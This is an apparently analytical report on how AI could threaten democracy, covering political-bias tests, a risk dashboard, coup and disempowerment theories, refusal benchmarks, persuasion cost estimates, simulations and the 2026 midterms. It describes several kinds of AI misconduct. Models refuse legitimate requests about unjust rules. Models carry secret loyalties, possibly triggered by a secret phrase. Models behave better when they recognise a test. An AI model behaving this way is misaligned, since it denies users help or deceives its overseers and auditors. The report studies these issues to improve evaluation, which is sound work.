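In English, all eight models tended to disagree with authoritarian statements. The models agreed with these statements more in Mandarin, where Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 3.86, above the scale's midpoint of 3.5. They also rated democratic leaders higher than authoritarian ones, but for most models the difference was smaller in Mandarin. Among the political figures they named as role models, 36% were authoritarian when the models answered in English and 42% when they answered in Mandarin. The names included Bashar al-Assad, the former Syrian president.

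The role-model result is probably the least worrying. The researchers point out that models seem to take "role model" to mean a historically important person. Models also have few democratic leaders to choose from in countries that have had few, and for countries under authoritarian rule, 67% of the political figures they named were authoritarian. Assad is still a bad answer to give a schoolchild who asks for a Syrian role model, but it doesn't show that the model would help a dictator.

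In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) tested whether questionnaires predict how models behave in more realistic use. They gave 17 models statements from 15 questionnaires, then gave the same models 1,000 requests from IssueBench to write about political issues. The models agreed with many authoritarian statements on the questionnaires, but no more than about 8% of their political writing was authoritarian. Across 14 of the models, multiple-choice answers had almost no correlation with the writing (0.01), though with so few models a moderate relationship is still possible. Questionnaire answers in the models' own words predicted the writing better, with a correlation of 0.65.

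A piece of writing counted as authoritarian if it showed any of three attitudes without enough criticism: support for harming people when an authority approves it, submission to authority, or strong commitment to traditional norms. Many people who value tradition also support free elections, so a model could score badly for views that threaten no democratic institution.

The study also illustrates how much graders' mistakes can matter. For the open answers to questionnaires, Einwiller and colleagues used a panel of three AI models and counted an answer as authoritarian only if all three agreed. The panel caught 38% of the authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula:

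true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the panel flags 10% of a model's answers, the estimated true share is (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03), or 20%. This correction improves the estimate but magnifies its uncertainty. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the estimate was 52%, with an error range of 34% to 100%.

When the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to promote authoritarian views, 15 of the 17 became more authoritarian. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused, and the instructions made no clear difference to YandexGPT 5. This may be the most useful result for a regulator. Any company that builds a product on a model can write such instructions, but a questionnaire given to the unmodified model would reveal little about their effect.

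### A dashboard for the public

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) combines many of these tests into grades that non-specialists can read. Its website covers 18 models and the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires providers to assess, using 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Because models may have seen those items in training, the researchers exclude the original versions from the grades. They reword each item and also place it in an invented work setting, with documents and instructions. They grade the replies and can show either the average result or the worst reply to each item.

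The published company grades appear to be based on the worst replies. In this table, higher scores are safer. The last two columns show the tests most directly about helping with harm, SocialHarmBench and PersuSafety. In PersuSafety, the model must accept or decline a job persuading someone for an unethical purpose.

| Company | Harmful manipulation | SocialHarmBench | PersuSafety |
|---|---|---|---|
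| Anthropic | C+ (59.8) | 91.7 | 84.9 |
| OpenAI | C+ (55.4) | 95.4 | 79.2 |
| Z.ai | C (48.1) | 81.4 | 76.3 |
| xAI | C− (41.4) | 72.5 | 51.3 |
| Alibaba | D+ (39.1) | 75.8 | 52.5 |
| Google | D+ (37.4) | 70.4 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek | D+ (35.0) | 65.0 | 25.4 |
| Meta | D (31.3) | 56.3 | 32.9 |
| Mistral | D (26.7) | 24.6 | 10.0 |

The manipulation grade is an unweighted average of eleven tests. Besides the two in the table, they include the F-scale, attitudes to world leaders, role models, scenarios about human rights, and whether the model notices when a famous quotation is misattributed. If only SocialHarmBench and PersuSafety counted, Anthropic and OpenAI would rise from C+ to A, and Mistral would fall from D to F+.

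Some of the other nine tests are doubtful evidence of manipulation. On attitudes to leaders, all the companies scored between 40 and 48, and Mistral, which came last overall, did best. The F-scale is a multiple-choice questionnaire of the kind that failed to predict political writing in Einwiller and colleagues' study. Another test tells the model to defend individual liberty and then state authority, and deducts points if its answers differ too much. xAI scored 0.2 out of 100. Following both instructions is legitimate in some uses, such as debate practice, although a low score does suggest that an owner could easily change the model's political stance.

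All eleven tests grade text that a model produced. None measures whether anybody believed the text or whether it affected an election, a court or a government agency. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that the dashboard is not a complete measure of systemic risk, but this limitation may be hard to convey with a letter grade. Of the 21 users they surveyed, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it doesn't represent.

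Rewording the items can also change what they test. A human checker found that 83% of a sample of reworded items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. Some bad grades may therefore come from items whose meaning had changed. The two AI graders agreed fairly well with people, though on manipulation they agreed with people somewhat less well than two people agreed with each other.

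Users of the dashboard can also choose how much a model's general ability should count against it:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is a capability score and *w* is the weight the user gives to capability. A model with a safety score of 60 and a capability score of 70 gets 60 if *w* is 0, about 42 if *w* is 0.5, and 30 if *w* is 1. Penalizing capability makes sense because a capable model that helps a propagandist is more dangerous than an incapable one. But when *w* is 1, the safety score has no effect, so a weak model that helps everybody would score higher than a strong model that never helps with anything harmful.

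### How AI could concentrate power

The dashboard has no grade for concentration of power, which isn't one of the Code's four compulsory risks. Two works from 2025 describe quite different ways AI could concentrate power.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state. Until now, even dictators have needed the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. The report describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle if it surpassed the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and cyberattacks.

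AI could help one person or a small group take power by three routes. The first is open loyalty to a leader, such as a president who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the president alone. The second is secret loyalty, in which the head of an AI company builds systems that appear to serve their users but really serve that person. An army might buy such systems after they had passed every security test. The third is exclusive access, in which a few people in a company or government could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack until they were strong enough to take over.

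*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without anyone planning it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues summarise this as the erosion of people's collective influence as AI gradually automates the economy, culture and government. The reasoning about governments that no longer need their citizens applies to companies too. Losses in one area can also lead to losses in another. For example, workers who lose their wages have less money to give to a campaign for better laws.

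The coup theory depends on a few people getting control of very capable systems before anyone stops them, but rivals with similar systems, or alert officials, could prevent this. The theory of gradual disempowerment depends on voters failing to use the power they still have, for example to tax the owners of AI. Voters might well use that power, but they would have to recognise the trend while their votes still counted.

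The theories also differ in what a model test could contribute. In a coup, an AI system could refuse an order, and a test could check whether it would. In the gradual version, a city asks a model to automate its payroll and a newspaper asks for help with headlines. The model ought to help both, just as it ought to help a parent write to a regulator.

### Requests for power

Developers say that their models should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese. In each of its 576 requests, a user wants to gain power without taking it from anyone, wants someone else to lose power, or wants to take power from someone else. The settings range from office politics to government.

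On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power, 14.5% of requests to reduce somebody else's and 23.6% of requests to take it. Refusals of requests to take power rose from 13.8% when one person would lose it to 41.3% when a whole society would. This is reassuring, since models should be most careful when a whole society could lose power. Swapping the user's and target's countries between the American and Chinese sides changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points, although the models refused slightly less often when the target was on the American side.

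The 41.3% figure is still hard to judge. The requests don't mention any method, so models can't refuse because a method is harmful or illegal, but the test also doesn't distinguish a coup from an election campaign. An opposition party running in an election is trying to take power from the people who have it, and a model should help with that. The models also answered without step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary check of eight models, reasoning made refusals less common, so the same models may refuse less in products that use it.

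Too much refusal can protect people who already have power. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In more than half of all cases, they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience but still declined to help. Such a model would refuse to help a journalist evade a censor, but might give the censor plenty of help because he is acting within the rules.

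A better test might use pairs of requests that differ in one relevant fact. In one version, an aide to the interior minister asks the model to draft an order postponing a local election by two weeks because of a flood, as the law allows. In the other, a court has forbidden the delay and the aide wants an order that gets around the ruling. A model should help with the first and refuse the second. Testers could score models on how much more often they help with the first kind of request than the second, so that a model that refuses everything gets no credit. The test still wouldn't cover cases where the aide doesn't mention the ruling.

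An official whose assistant refuses can also switch to another one. Average refusal rates for requests about power ranged from 1.0% to 35.1% across the 24 models that Martorell and colleagues tested. When many models can do a task, whether a user gets help depends largely on the most permissive of them. A strict developer's refusals then mostly protect its own reputation, unless its model is much better than the others.

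Refusals matter more once a model is part of an institution, because it can't be replaced quickly. If the software that runs an army's logistics refuses a would-be dictator's unlawful order, it could delay him as a reluctant general might. Developers should therefore test how the model responds to such orders in the system that the army or ministry will use, with its real tools and instructions.

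### Loyalty to an owner

The open and secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe need different tests. Open loyalty is mostly obedience to whoever writes the system's instructions. A tester can write instructions that make the model an assistant to a head of government, then give it an order from that leader to delete evidence a court has requested. Einwiller and colleagues ran a mild version of this test with hidden instructions, which most models followed. Developers want models to follow a customer's instructions in nearly all other cases, so the tester has to check that the model stops obeying at the right point.

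A tester could look for a secret loyalty by changing only the names in a request. The tester might ask the model to assess the same evidence of fraud against its developer's chief executive and then against a rival's, or to advise a parliament on a law that would help one company or the other. A consistent difference in the answers would be suspicious, though it could also come from what the training data said about those people or companies.

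This method works badly if the loyalty appears only in rare situations. Suppose a model betrays its users in one situation in 100,000. A tester who tries 10,000 random situations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it happen. Someone who plants a loyalty may also be in charge of the company's safety tests, and can make it appear even less often, for example by tying it to a secret phrase.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties. Such an audit would need to cover more than the model's answers. Outside auditors could examine the training data, check who had changed it, and confirm that customers receive the model the company trained. A company's own review process doesn't always stop one person from changing what a product does, as the unauthorised change to Grok's instructions showed.

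### What to measure outside the model

No test of a model can show its developer's market share, who controls the computing power, or whether a government could manage without its supplier. These facts can also change while the model stays the same. If a ministry with three AI suppliers cancelled two of the contracts, the third supplier's model would get the same test results as before, but the ministry would depend on it entirely.

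Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies share their most advanced systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also recommend diversifying suppliers and keeping records of how institutions make decisions. Governments could track their progress with figures such as these:

- the number of independent suppliers behind each essential public service
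- how long the service would take to move to another supplier
- the share of decisions that human staff could still make if the AI stopped working
- the share of AI computing power that the largest owners control
- how far a company's best internal model is ahead of what anyone else can use, and how many people have access to it

A count of suppliers can be misleading, because one may do nearly all the work. A common solution is to divide 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives an "effective" number of suppliers. Four suppliers that each do a quarter of the work count as four. If one does 70% and the others do 10% each, the result is 1 / (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.9. Martorell and colleagues weighted their 24 models by a month of requests on OpenRouter, a service used mostly by developers, and report 5.3 effective models. The number is this low because GPT-5.6 Luna alone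 had 40% of the requests.

The shares should refer to the underlying models and not just to the companies that sell them, because a government with four contractors that all use the same model is still exposed to a single developer. The time needed to switch is perhaps the most useful figure on the list, and a ministry can measure it by running one office on a different supplier's system for a week. Nobody knows how low these numbers can go before the public loses control, so they can show that a government is becoming more dependent but can't provide a threshold for blocking a model's release.

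### When a model recognises a test

All the refusal tests depend on models treating test prompts like real requests. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, its measured refusal rate will be higher than its rate in real use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, and that one unreleased model nearly always considered that it might be in an evaluation.

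Many of the prompts are easy to recognise as tests. Few real propagandists would announce that they want to divide society and undermine feminist movements, as one prompt in SocialHarmBench does. This is one reason Emmerson and colleagues put their items into invented work settings. Across all four risks, 11 of the 18 models gave less safe replies in those settings than to the original prompts, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 72 to 52. This is consistent with models being more careful when a prompt looks like a test, but the settings also pressured them to finish a task. The other seven gave safer replies in the work settings, perhaps because the extra detail made the harm clearer or because the settings themselves looked like a test.

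Even without any such ability in its model, a company could deceive auditors by giving one model to users who look like auditors and another to everyone else. Einwiller and colleagues, who raise this possibility, saw no evidence of it, but they also did nothing to hide who they were. Auditors can make such deception harder by using ordinary accounts and spreading their questions over several weeks. A developer can check its test results against real use by finding similar requests in its records and comparing how often the model refused them.

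## Risk models and simulated societies

Tests of a model produce persuasion scores, error rates and refusal rates. A regulator deciding whether to allow its release would rather know how many votes the model might change, or whether mail written with it could overwhelm a government agency. To predict these effects, researchers can multiply a test score by estimates of the other factors the harm depends on, or they can simulate a society with AI agents and observe the results.

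### From a persuasion score to a number of votes

A model can change an election result only if several things happen in a row. Voters have to come across it (exposure) and pay attention to it. It has to change some of their minds, and the change has to last until they vote. Opponents may win some of these voters back (counter-persuasion), and institutions may respond, for example when a phone company blocks a campaign's messages. A simple estimate multiplies these factors:

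votes gained = people reached × share who engage × effect per person × share that lasts × share that survives the other side's campaign × share that survives any official response

Suppose a campaign texts one million voters and invites them to chat with a bot. If 1.7% reply, a rate reported from real campaigning, the campaign gets 17,000 replies. If 10 to 20% of those people go on to have a proper conversation, the bot has 1,700 to 3,400 conversations. A 5-point shift in vote choice then yields 85 to 170 votes.

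If 20 million voters consulted a popular assistant and a slight slant in its answers changed the vote of one in a thousand, 20,000 votes would change.

Every number here is an assumption, though some have more behind them than others:

| Factor | Texting campaign | Popular assistant | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 1 million | 20 million | Invented |
| Share who engage | 1.7% × 10–20% | 100% | Reply rate from real campaigning, the rest guessed |
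| Shift in vote choice | 5 points | 0.1 points | Guesses, guided by experiments |
| Share of the shift that lasts | 100% | 100% | Too generous |
| Loss to the other side's campaign | None | None | Too generous |
| Loss to official response | None | None | Too generous |
| Votes gained | 85–170 | 20,000 | |

The 5-point shift is within the range of changes in voting intention in Lin's experiments. The 0.1-point shift is a tenth of the effect that Velez's team estimated for eight weeks of hidden persuasion, and they couldn't distinguish that effect from zero.

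A conversation with the texting bot is 50 times as persuasive as one with the assistant, yet the assistant gains more than 100 times as many votes because it reaches thousands of times as many people. Doubling the bot's persuasiveness would gain the campaign at most another 170 votes. The campaign would have to text between 118 million and 235 million people for the original bot to gain as many votes as the assistant. The result depends mostly on how many people each system reaches, which no test of a model measures.

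The generous assumptions inflate both totals. If only a third of the shift lasted, both would fall by two thirds and the comparison would stay the same. But counter-persuasion could affect the two cases differently. If a rival assistant with as many users leaned the other way, the 20,000 votes would roughly cancel out.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* combines exposure and persuasion in one estimate. It draws on the political scientist John Zaller's view that people must *receive* a message before they can *accept* it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to receive the message.

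To measure reception, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta that invited people to talk to a chatbot. The first campaign cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. The second offered people $1 to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, 102 wrote at least once and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least twice.

A conversation from the unpaid campaign cost $3.68, including five cents for running the model. The researchers assumed that each conversation raised support for a policy by 5 percentage points, roughly the effect that remained about a month after the chats in their first survey experiment. Dividing $3.68 by 0.05 gives $74 per persuaded voter. The figure was $53 with the paid advertisement and $48 when people were recruited through Prolific.

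The figure for ordinary campaigning, $100, rests on a much harsher assumption. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used 1%, because real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They also assumed a price of $50 per thousand views. With these figures, the cost has a simple form:

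cost per persuaded voter = $1 / share of the survey effect that remains

If advertisements keep 1% of their survey effect, they cost $100 per persuaded voter. At the experts' median of 14%, they cost about $7. Advertisements become cheaper than all three chatbot methods once they keep slightly more than 2% of their effect. However, the chatbot costs are based on the assumption that chatbots keep 100% of theirs. If chatbots also kept only 14%, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter.

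The researchers acknowledge this imbalance, which made sense because they wanted to avoid understating the danger of chatbots. But it means that the finding that chatbots are cheaper comes mostly from their assumptions. The finding about reception is better supported because they observed it, though the response may have been unusually good because people could see that a university had placed the advertisements. Chen and colleagues later found that newer models beat campaign videos in surveys, but this improves only acceptance and doesn't get more people to answer an advertisement.

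### Borrowing from nuclear safety

Engineers have multiplied chains of probabilities like these for half a century. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 used *event trees*, which start with a fault such as a loss of coolant and branch at each safety system, depending on whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the tree gives the probability of the outcome at its end. *Fault trees* work backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

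In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to examine whether such methods could work for AI. They focus on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so applying their conclusions to democracy is an extrapolation. Still, most of the difficulties they describe seem at least as serious for risks to democracy.

They point out that drawing up the chain is useful even before anyone has numbers for it, because it exposes assumptions and bottlenecks. An event tree for the New Hampshire robocalls would have branches for whether the voice software refuses, whether the phone company carries the calls, whether voters believe them, and whether officials can correct them in time. A regulator with that tree might well decide to start with the phone company.

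Putting numbers on the branches is harder. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor's known parts fail, but no such list exists for a general-purpose model or for politics. Computer security has a shared catalogue of the steps attackers take, MITRE ATT&CK, but nobody has made an equivalent for manipulation. A risk model therefore covers only the scenarios somebody thought of, and workshop participants warned that many current estimates may be lower bounds.

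The factors also depend on one another. Five factors form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45, but most current risk models assume that none are. Suppose an estimate has six factors, each probably right to within a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, so the result is probably right to within a factor of 2^√6, or about 5.5. If the errors are all in the same direction, the result can be wrong by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. In an election, the factors may well be related. For example, a bitter, close race might make more people answer a campaign's texts but leave fewer of them undecided.

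Bayesian networks, which let the probability of one event depend on others, can represent some of this. Standard versions can't represent feedback loops such as the comment flood, in which comments slow the agency and the delay gives everyone a reason to submit more. Most risk models also describe a system at a single point in time. Unlike a cooling pump, a political campaign might change its behaviour in response to a safety report.

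The most basic problem is checking a risk model's estimates. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that Jackson and colleagues consider have not happened. Elections happen often and officials count the votes, but the count doesn't show what AI changed, because nobody can observe the same election without AI.

Researchers can still check individual links in the chain with randomised trials, as Velez's team did for hidden persuasion in daily use.

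### Elections and networks of AI agents

Risk models that multiply factors treat voters as separate individuals, whereas simulations are meant to include how people influence one another. Researchers write a profile for each simulated person, such as a 45-year-old churchgoing farmer who usually votes conservative, and have a language model answer as that person. The simulated people can read one another's posts, reply and vote. Researchers can then rerun the simulation with one thing changed, which is impossible with a real country.

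*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) recreates a Facebook experiment with 61 million users. In the original, a message showing which friends had voted raised turnout, while a plain reminder had no measurable effect. The simulation had 20,000 agents with profiles from US census data, linked by a real Twitter follower network. The social message raised their turnout by 5.6% and the plain reminder raised it by 1.2%.

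The simulation reproduced the order of the two messages' effects, but the researchers describe the effects as amplified. They suspect this is because the agents had no offline lives or distractions. The agents could also see the message every time they logged in, whereas Facebook showed it only on election day. Because the experiment is well known, its result was probably in the language models' training data.

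*FlockVote* (2025) avoided that last problem by simulating the 2024 US presidential election mainly with a model from April 2024, whose training data couldn't have included the result. It placed 1,000 agents in each of seven swing states and matched the real winner in all but Nevada, where it put Kamala Harris ahead by 0.17%. Those matches are weaker evidence than six independent successes would be, because swing states tend to move together, and a simulation that leans slightly towards the winner will get nearly all of them right.

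Researchers have done less of this work outside the United States. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) notes that all earlier census-based election simulations with AI agents were built for the United States. In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) simulated elections in seven countries with different voting systems. The best of their four models identified the largest party in only two countries, Germany and Japan. It ranked the parties roughly correctly in four, but that success is partly circular because the researchers had given the agents the parties' vote shares from the previous election.

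Onami and colleagues also simulated a parliament and gave it 100 fictional bills for each country. When Llama 3.1 played the legislators, 90% of the bills became law, compared with 52% when Gemma 4 did. Removing party discipline lowered the share of bills that became law by 20 percentage points with Gemma 4 and raised it by 12 with Qwen 3. A real parliament could learn very little about party discipline from this simulation, because even the direction of the effect depends on which model plays the legislators.

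Much smaller changes can also have large effects. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers described every agent as strategic and keen to maximise its own score, using a paragraph in some runs and a bulleted list in others. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a list. The gap was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5, but only about one point with DeepSeek V3.2.

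Some details mattered less. In a simulated social network of 100 users, giving the agents a longer memory made no clear difference to how much they kept to their own side, and showing them ten posts at a time instead of five made a small one. But researchers can't tell which details matter without testing them, and few do. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review, found that validation is still a key weakness of the field and argues that language models may make validation harder because their workings are opaque. *TeleTwin* (2026), which calibrates a simulated version of the messaging service Telegram, mentions an earlier platform simulator whose case study included no comparison with real data from the platform.

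### Stress-testing an institution

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose using simulations to find out when institutions fail. Researchers could flood a simulated comment system, regulatory process or public forum with AI-generated participation and look for the volume at which officials can no longer pick out the useful comments. They could also measure how varied opinion remains when most participants use the same model. The team acknowledges that simulated citizens inherit the biases of the models that generate them, so researchers would have to calibrate the results against real data.

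The simulations would also help set the proposal's Institutional Safety Levels, which tie particular uses of AI to required safeguards. A court might use AI to draft research memos with few restrictions. If it also used AI for bail recommendations, it would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, offer an appeal and have a human approve each decision.

Part of a stress test can be done without AI agents. In the pesticide example, fifty officials who spend five minutes on each comment can read about 192,000 comments in forty working days. If more arrive, they fall behind, whatever the comments contain. It is harder to predict whether they would notice the ten comments that contain something new, and real officials would be better subjects for that test than simulated ones. An agency could give its staff a mixture of old comments and AI-written ones, plant ten important facts among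 them, and count how many of those facts reach the final summary.

A realistic test also has to let the institution react. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 recent surges in demand that officials or other credible sources had linked to AI, including freedom-of-information requests in Australia and lawsuits in German social courts. Governments responded to 56% of them, for example with new AI tools, fees or limits on access. The strain was moderate, and the responses seemed to work. The collection can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and some surges began before ChatGPT came out.

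These cases suggest that a forecast that leaves out institutions' responses will exaggerate the backlog. When authorities in Germany and Japan received AI-assisted submissions to public consultations, they dismissed responses in batches. That solved the workload problem but excluded any sincere comments in those batches. Fees have a similar drawback, since they deter poorer people most. A stress test should therefore measure how many genuine contributions still reach a decision-maker, as well as the size of the backlog.

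Schmitz and colleagues offer a simpler way to decide which services to test first. They think the near-term risk is highest where a successful claim is worth money and complicated paperwork once discouraged people from applying, as with tax returns and court claims. A government can check its services for both features without simulating people.

### When an estimate can guide a release

An estimate can guide a decision if the decision would be the same for every plausible value of the factors nobody has measured. The texting campaign nearly meets this condition. If ten times as many people replied, 20% of them stayed, and the bot shifted their vote choice by 20 points, a million texts would still yield only 6,800 votes. That could matter in a very close race, but a developer could reasonably conclude that texting bots alone are a weak reason to withhold a model.

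The estimate for the popular assistant is much less useful as a forecast. If the shift could be anything from zero to one point, the result could be anything from zero to 200,000 votes, so whoever chooses the shift has also chosen the answer. An experiment would struggle to settle it. If voters are evenly split, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point shift gives the number of people needed in each group:

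n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.001² ≈ 3.9 million

Asking people about their voting intentions beforehand would reduce this, but even a tenfold reduction would leave 390,000 people per group.

The estimate does help the developer decide where to look. A company that already runs a popular assistant can count its users, so exposure is the factor it knows best. If 20 million of those users are voters, a slant far too small for any experiment to detect could still change thousands of votes. The developer therefore has good reason to check the answers themselves for slant.

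Comparisons between options are usually safer to rely on than estimates of total risk. A company that first releases a model to 1% of its users cuts exposure to a hundredth, however persuasive the model is. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that when several risk models are used together, two of them may give very different estimates of the expected damage but still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. That can be enough to choose a safeguard. A rule that blocks releases above a certain level of risk needs stronger evidence, because it requires an upper bound on the risk and most current methods give a lower bound.

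Simulations need at least as much caution. Ye and colleagues would accept light checks on a simulation used to come up with ideas, but want the strictest checks before anyone bases policy on one. A conclusion used for policy should still hold with a different language model, different wording, and a different but equally reasonable design. The simulated parliament's conclusion does not hold when the language model changes.

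Participants in Jackson's workshop also wanted modellers to record the evidence for each assumption and revise the estimate when an assumption stops being true. For the texting campaign, the assumed 1.7% reply rate could become too low if a messaging app put the bot at the top of everyone's chat list. If half of the million voters replied, the campaign would gain 2,500 to 5,000 votes with the same model.

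## What has been observed after release

Estimates of how many votes a chatbot could win depend on guesses about who will respond to it and how long they will keep talking. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 provided data to replace some of those guesses, because campaigns used AI openly and spent substantial sums on it.

### Advertisements and text messages in the midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks American political advertising, counted how much campaigns spent on showing ads made or altered with AI. Its first count was at least $19.7 million by late May (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By early September, the figure was just under $80 million for 164 ads (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The number of ads had reached 220 by mid-October (Greenwood, *Political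 Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). Spending eventually reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

The ratio is less dramatic than it sounds because it implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 on such ads in 2024. Almost any serious use after that would have been a huge increase. All political advertising in the cycle passed $7 billion, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026), so the identified AI ads account for less than 3% of the money. The true share is higher because the project finds these ads through news reports, visual clues and AI disclaimers, and more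 than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

AI-generated political ads don't seem to have won many votes. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, think campaigns are still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. But only a third of the ad money in that race in late October supported him, so ordinary advertising didn't win the race for his opponent either.

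Votes may also be the wrong measure of AI's effects. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates, based on Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles, that AI campaign videos mostly spread among people who already like the candidate, which can bring in donations and followers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that he worries less about people being duped than about politicians dismissing genuine recordings as fakes. That would make recordings less useful for holding politicians to account, and election results would not show this harm.

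Text-message chatbots resemble the laboratory experiments more closely because voters can reply to them. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns give a language model approved material and have it text voters, record what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One bot can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used one because he saw it as another way to make people feel listened to.

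In two reported cases, few of the targeted voters replied. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign's report to CBS News that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. A group supporting Chris Taylor, a candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, told Wisconsin Public Radio that it texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and got just over 10,000 responses, or about 0.9%.

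In OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), a partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells these bots, gives a higher reply rate of 5 to 10%. He says 10 to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more messages. But his totals are 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. He also stresses how much campaigns can now hear from voters. A record of what thousands of voters said may be more useful to a campaign than the few people its bot persuades.

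Researchers and policy experts met at an event held by New York University and Georgetown University a few days before the vote, so their conclusions about AI and elections concern how people use AI and what it tells them, not the result. Bode and Groome report that Jonathan Nagler of NYU presented data from Grok and from donated ChatGPT conversations, in which 5 to 18% of queries were political. Most of these were requests for facts, and far fewer were for judgements, such as whom to vote for. Lia Merivaki surveyed election officials, who were worried about public trust in the voting process as well as accuracy. They consider trust their most valuable asset and have little control over what AI systems produce about them.

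### The case that laboratory persuasion fails in the field

Tadepalli argues from this record that the persuasion measured in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world. Frontier models beat champion debaters at changing strangers' minds, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use one, so the effects should be visible by now. But campaigns concede that the ads did little, and hardly anyone answered the bots. If AI messages had worked, there should have been a late swing towards the Republicans, who bought most of the ads, but the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

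His explanation is that persuasion is easier in experiments. Participants trust the AI by default and probably don't hold their views very strongly. They have also agreed to pay attention, whereas a canvasser first has to get people to listen.

Simon had made a more cautious version of the argument two months before the election. He accepts that the persuasion is real but expects several bottlenecks, starting with attention, to limit its influence for the foreseeable future. He agrees with the other version about the likely size of the effect today, but differs from it in that he thinks the influence would grow if somebody solved the attention problem.

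The polling evidence is the weakest part of Tadepalli's case. In 2020, when there were no AI ads, national polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by nearly four points. Polls miss by that much when the people who answer them differ from the people who vote. An ad that changed minds in September would also have produced no late swing, because those voters would have told pollsters their new preference by October. And if AI ads had gained the Republicans half a point in the last week, the polls would have been off by 4 points instead of 4.5. The results make it very unlikely that whoever buys the most AI will win by a landslide, but they can't distinguish a small effect from none.

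A campaign that made an ad with AI would usually have made it some other way and bought the same airtime. The effect of using AI is therefore the difference between how the AI ad influenced voters and how the ad they would otherwise have seen would have influenced them. That difference could be close to zero even if both ads worked well.

Tadepalli's remaining evidence includes hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. He doubts that an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but a successful fake account looks like an ordinary person with a reasonable opinion, so nobody would have identified it as fake and included it in the evidence.

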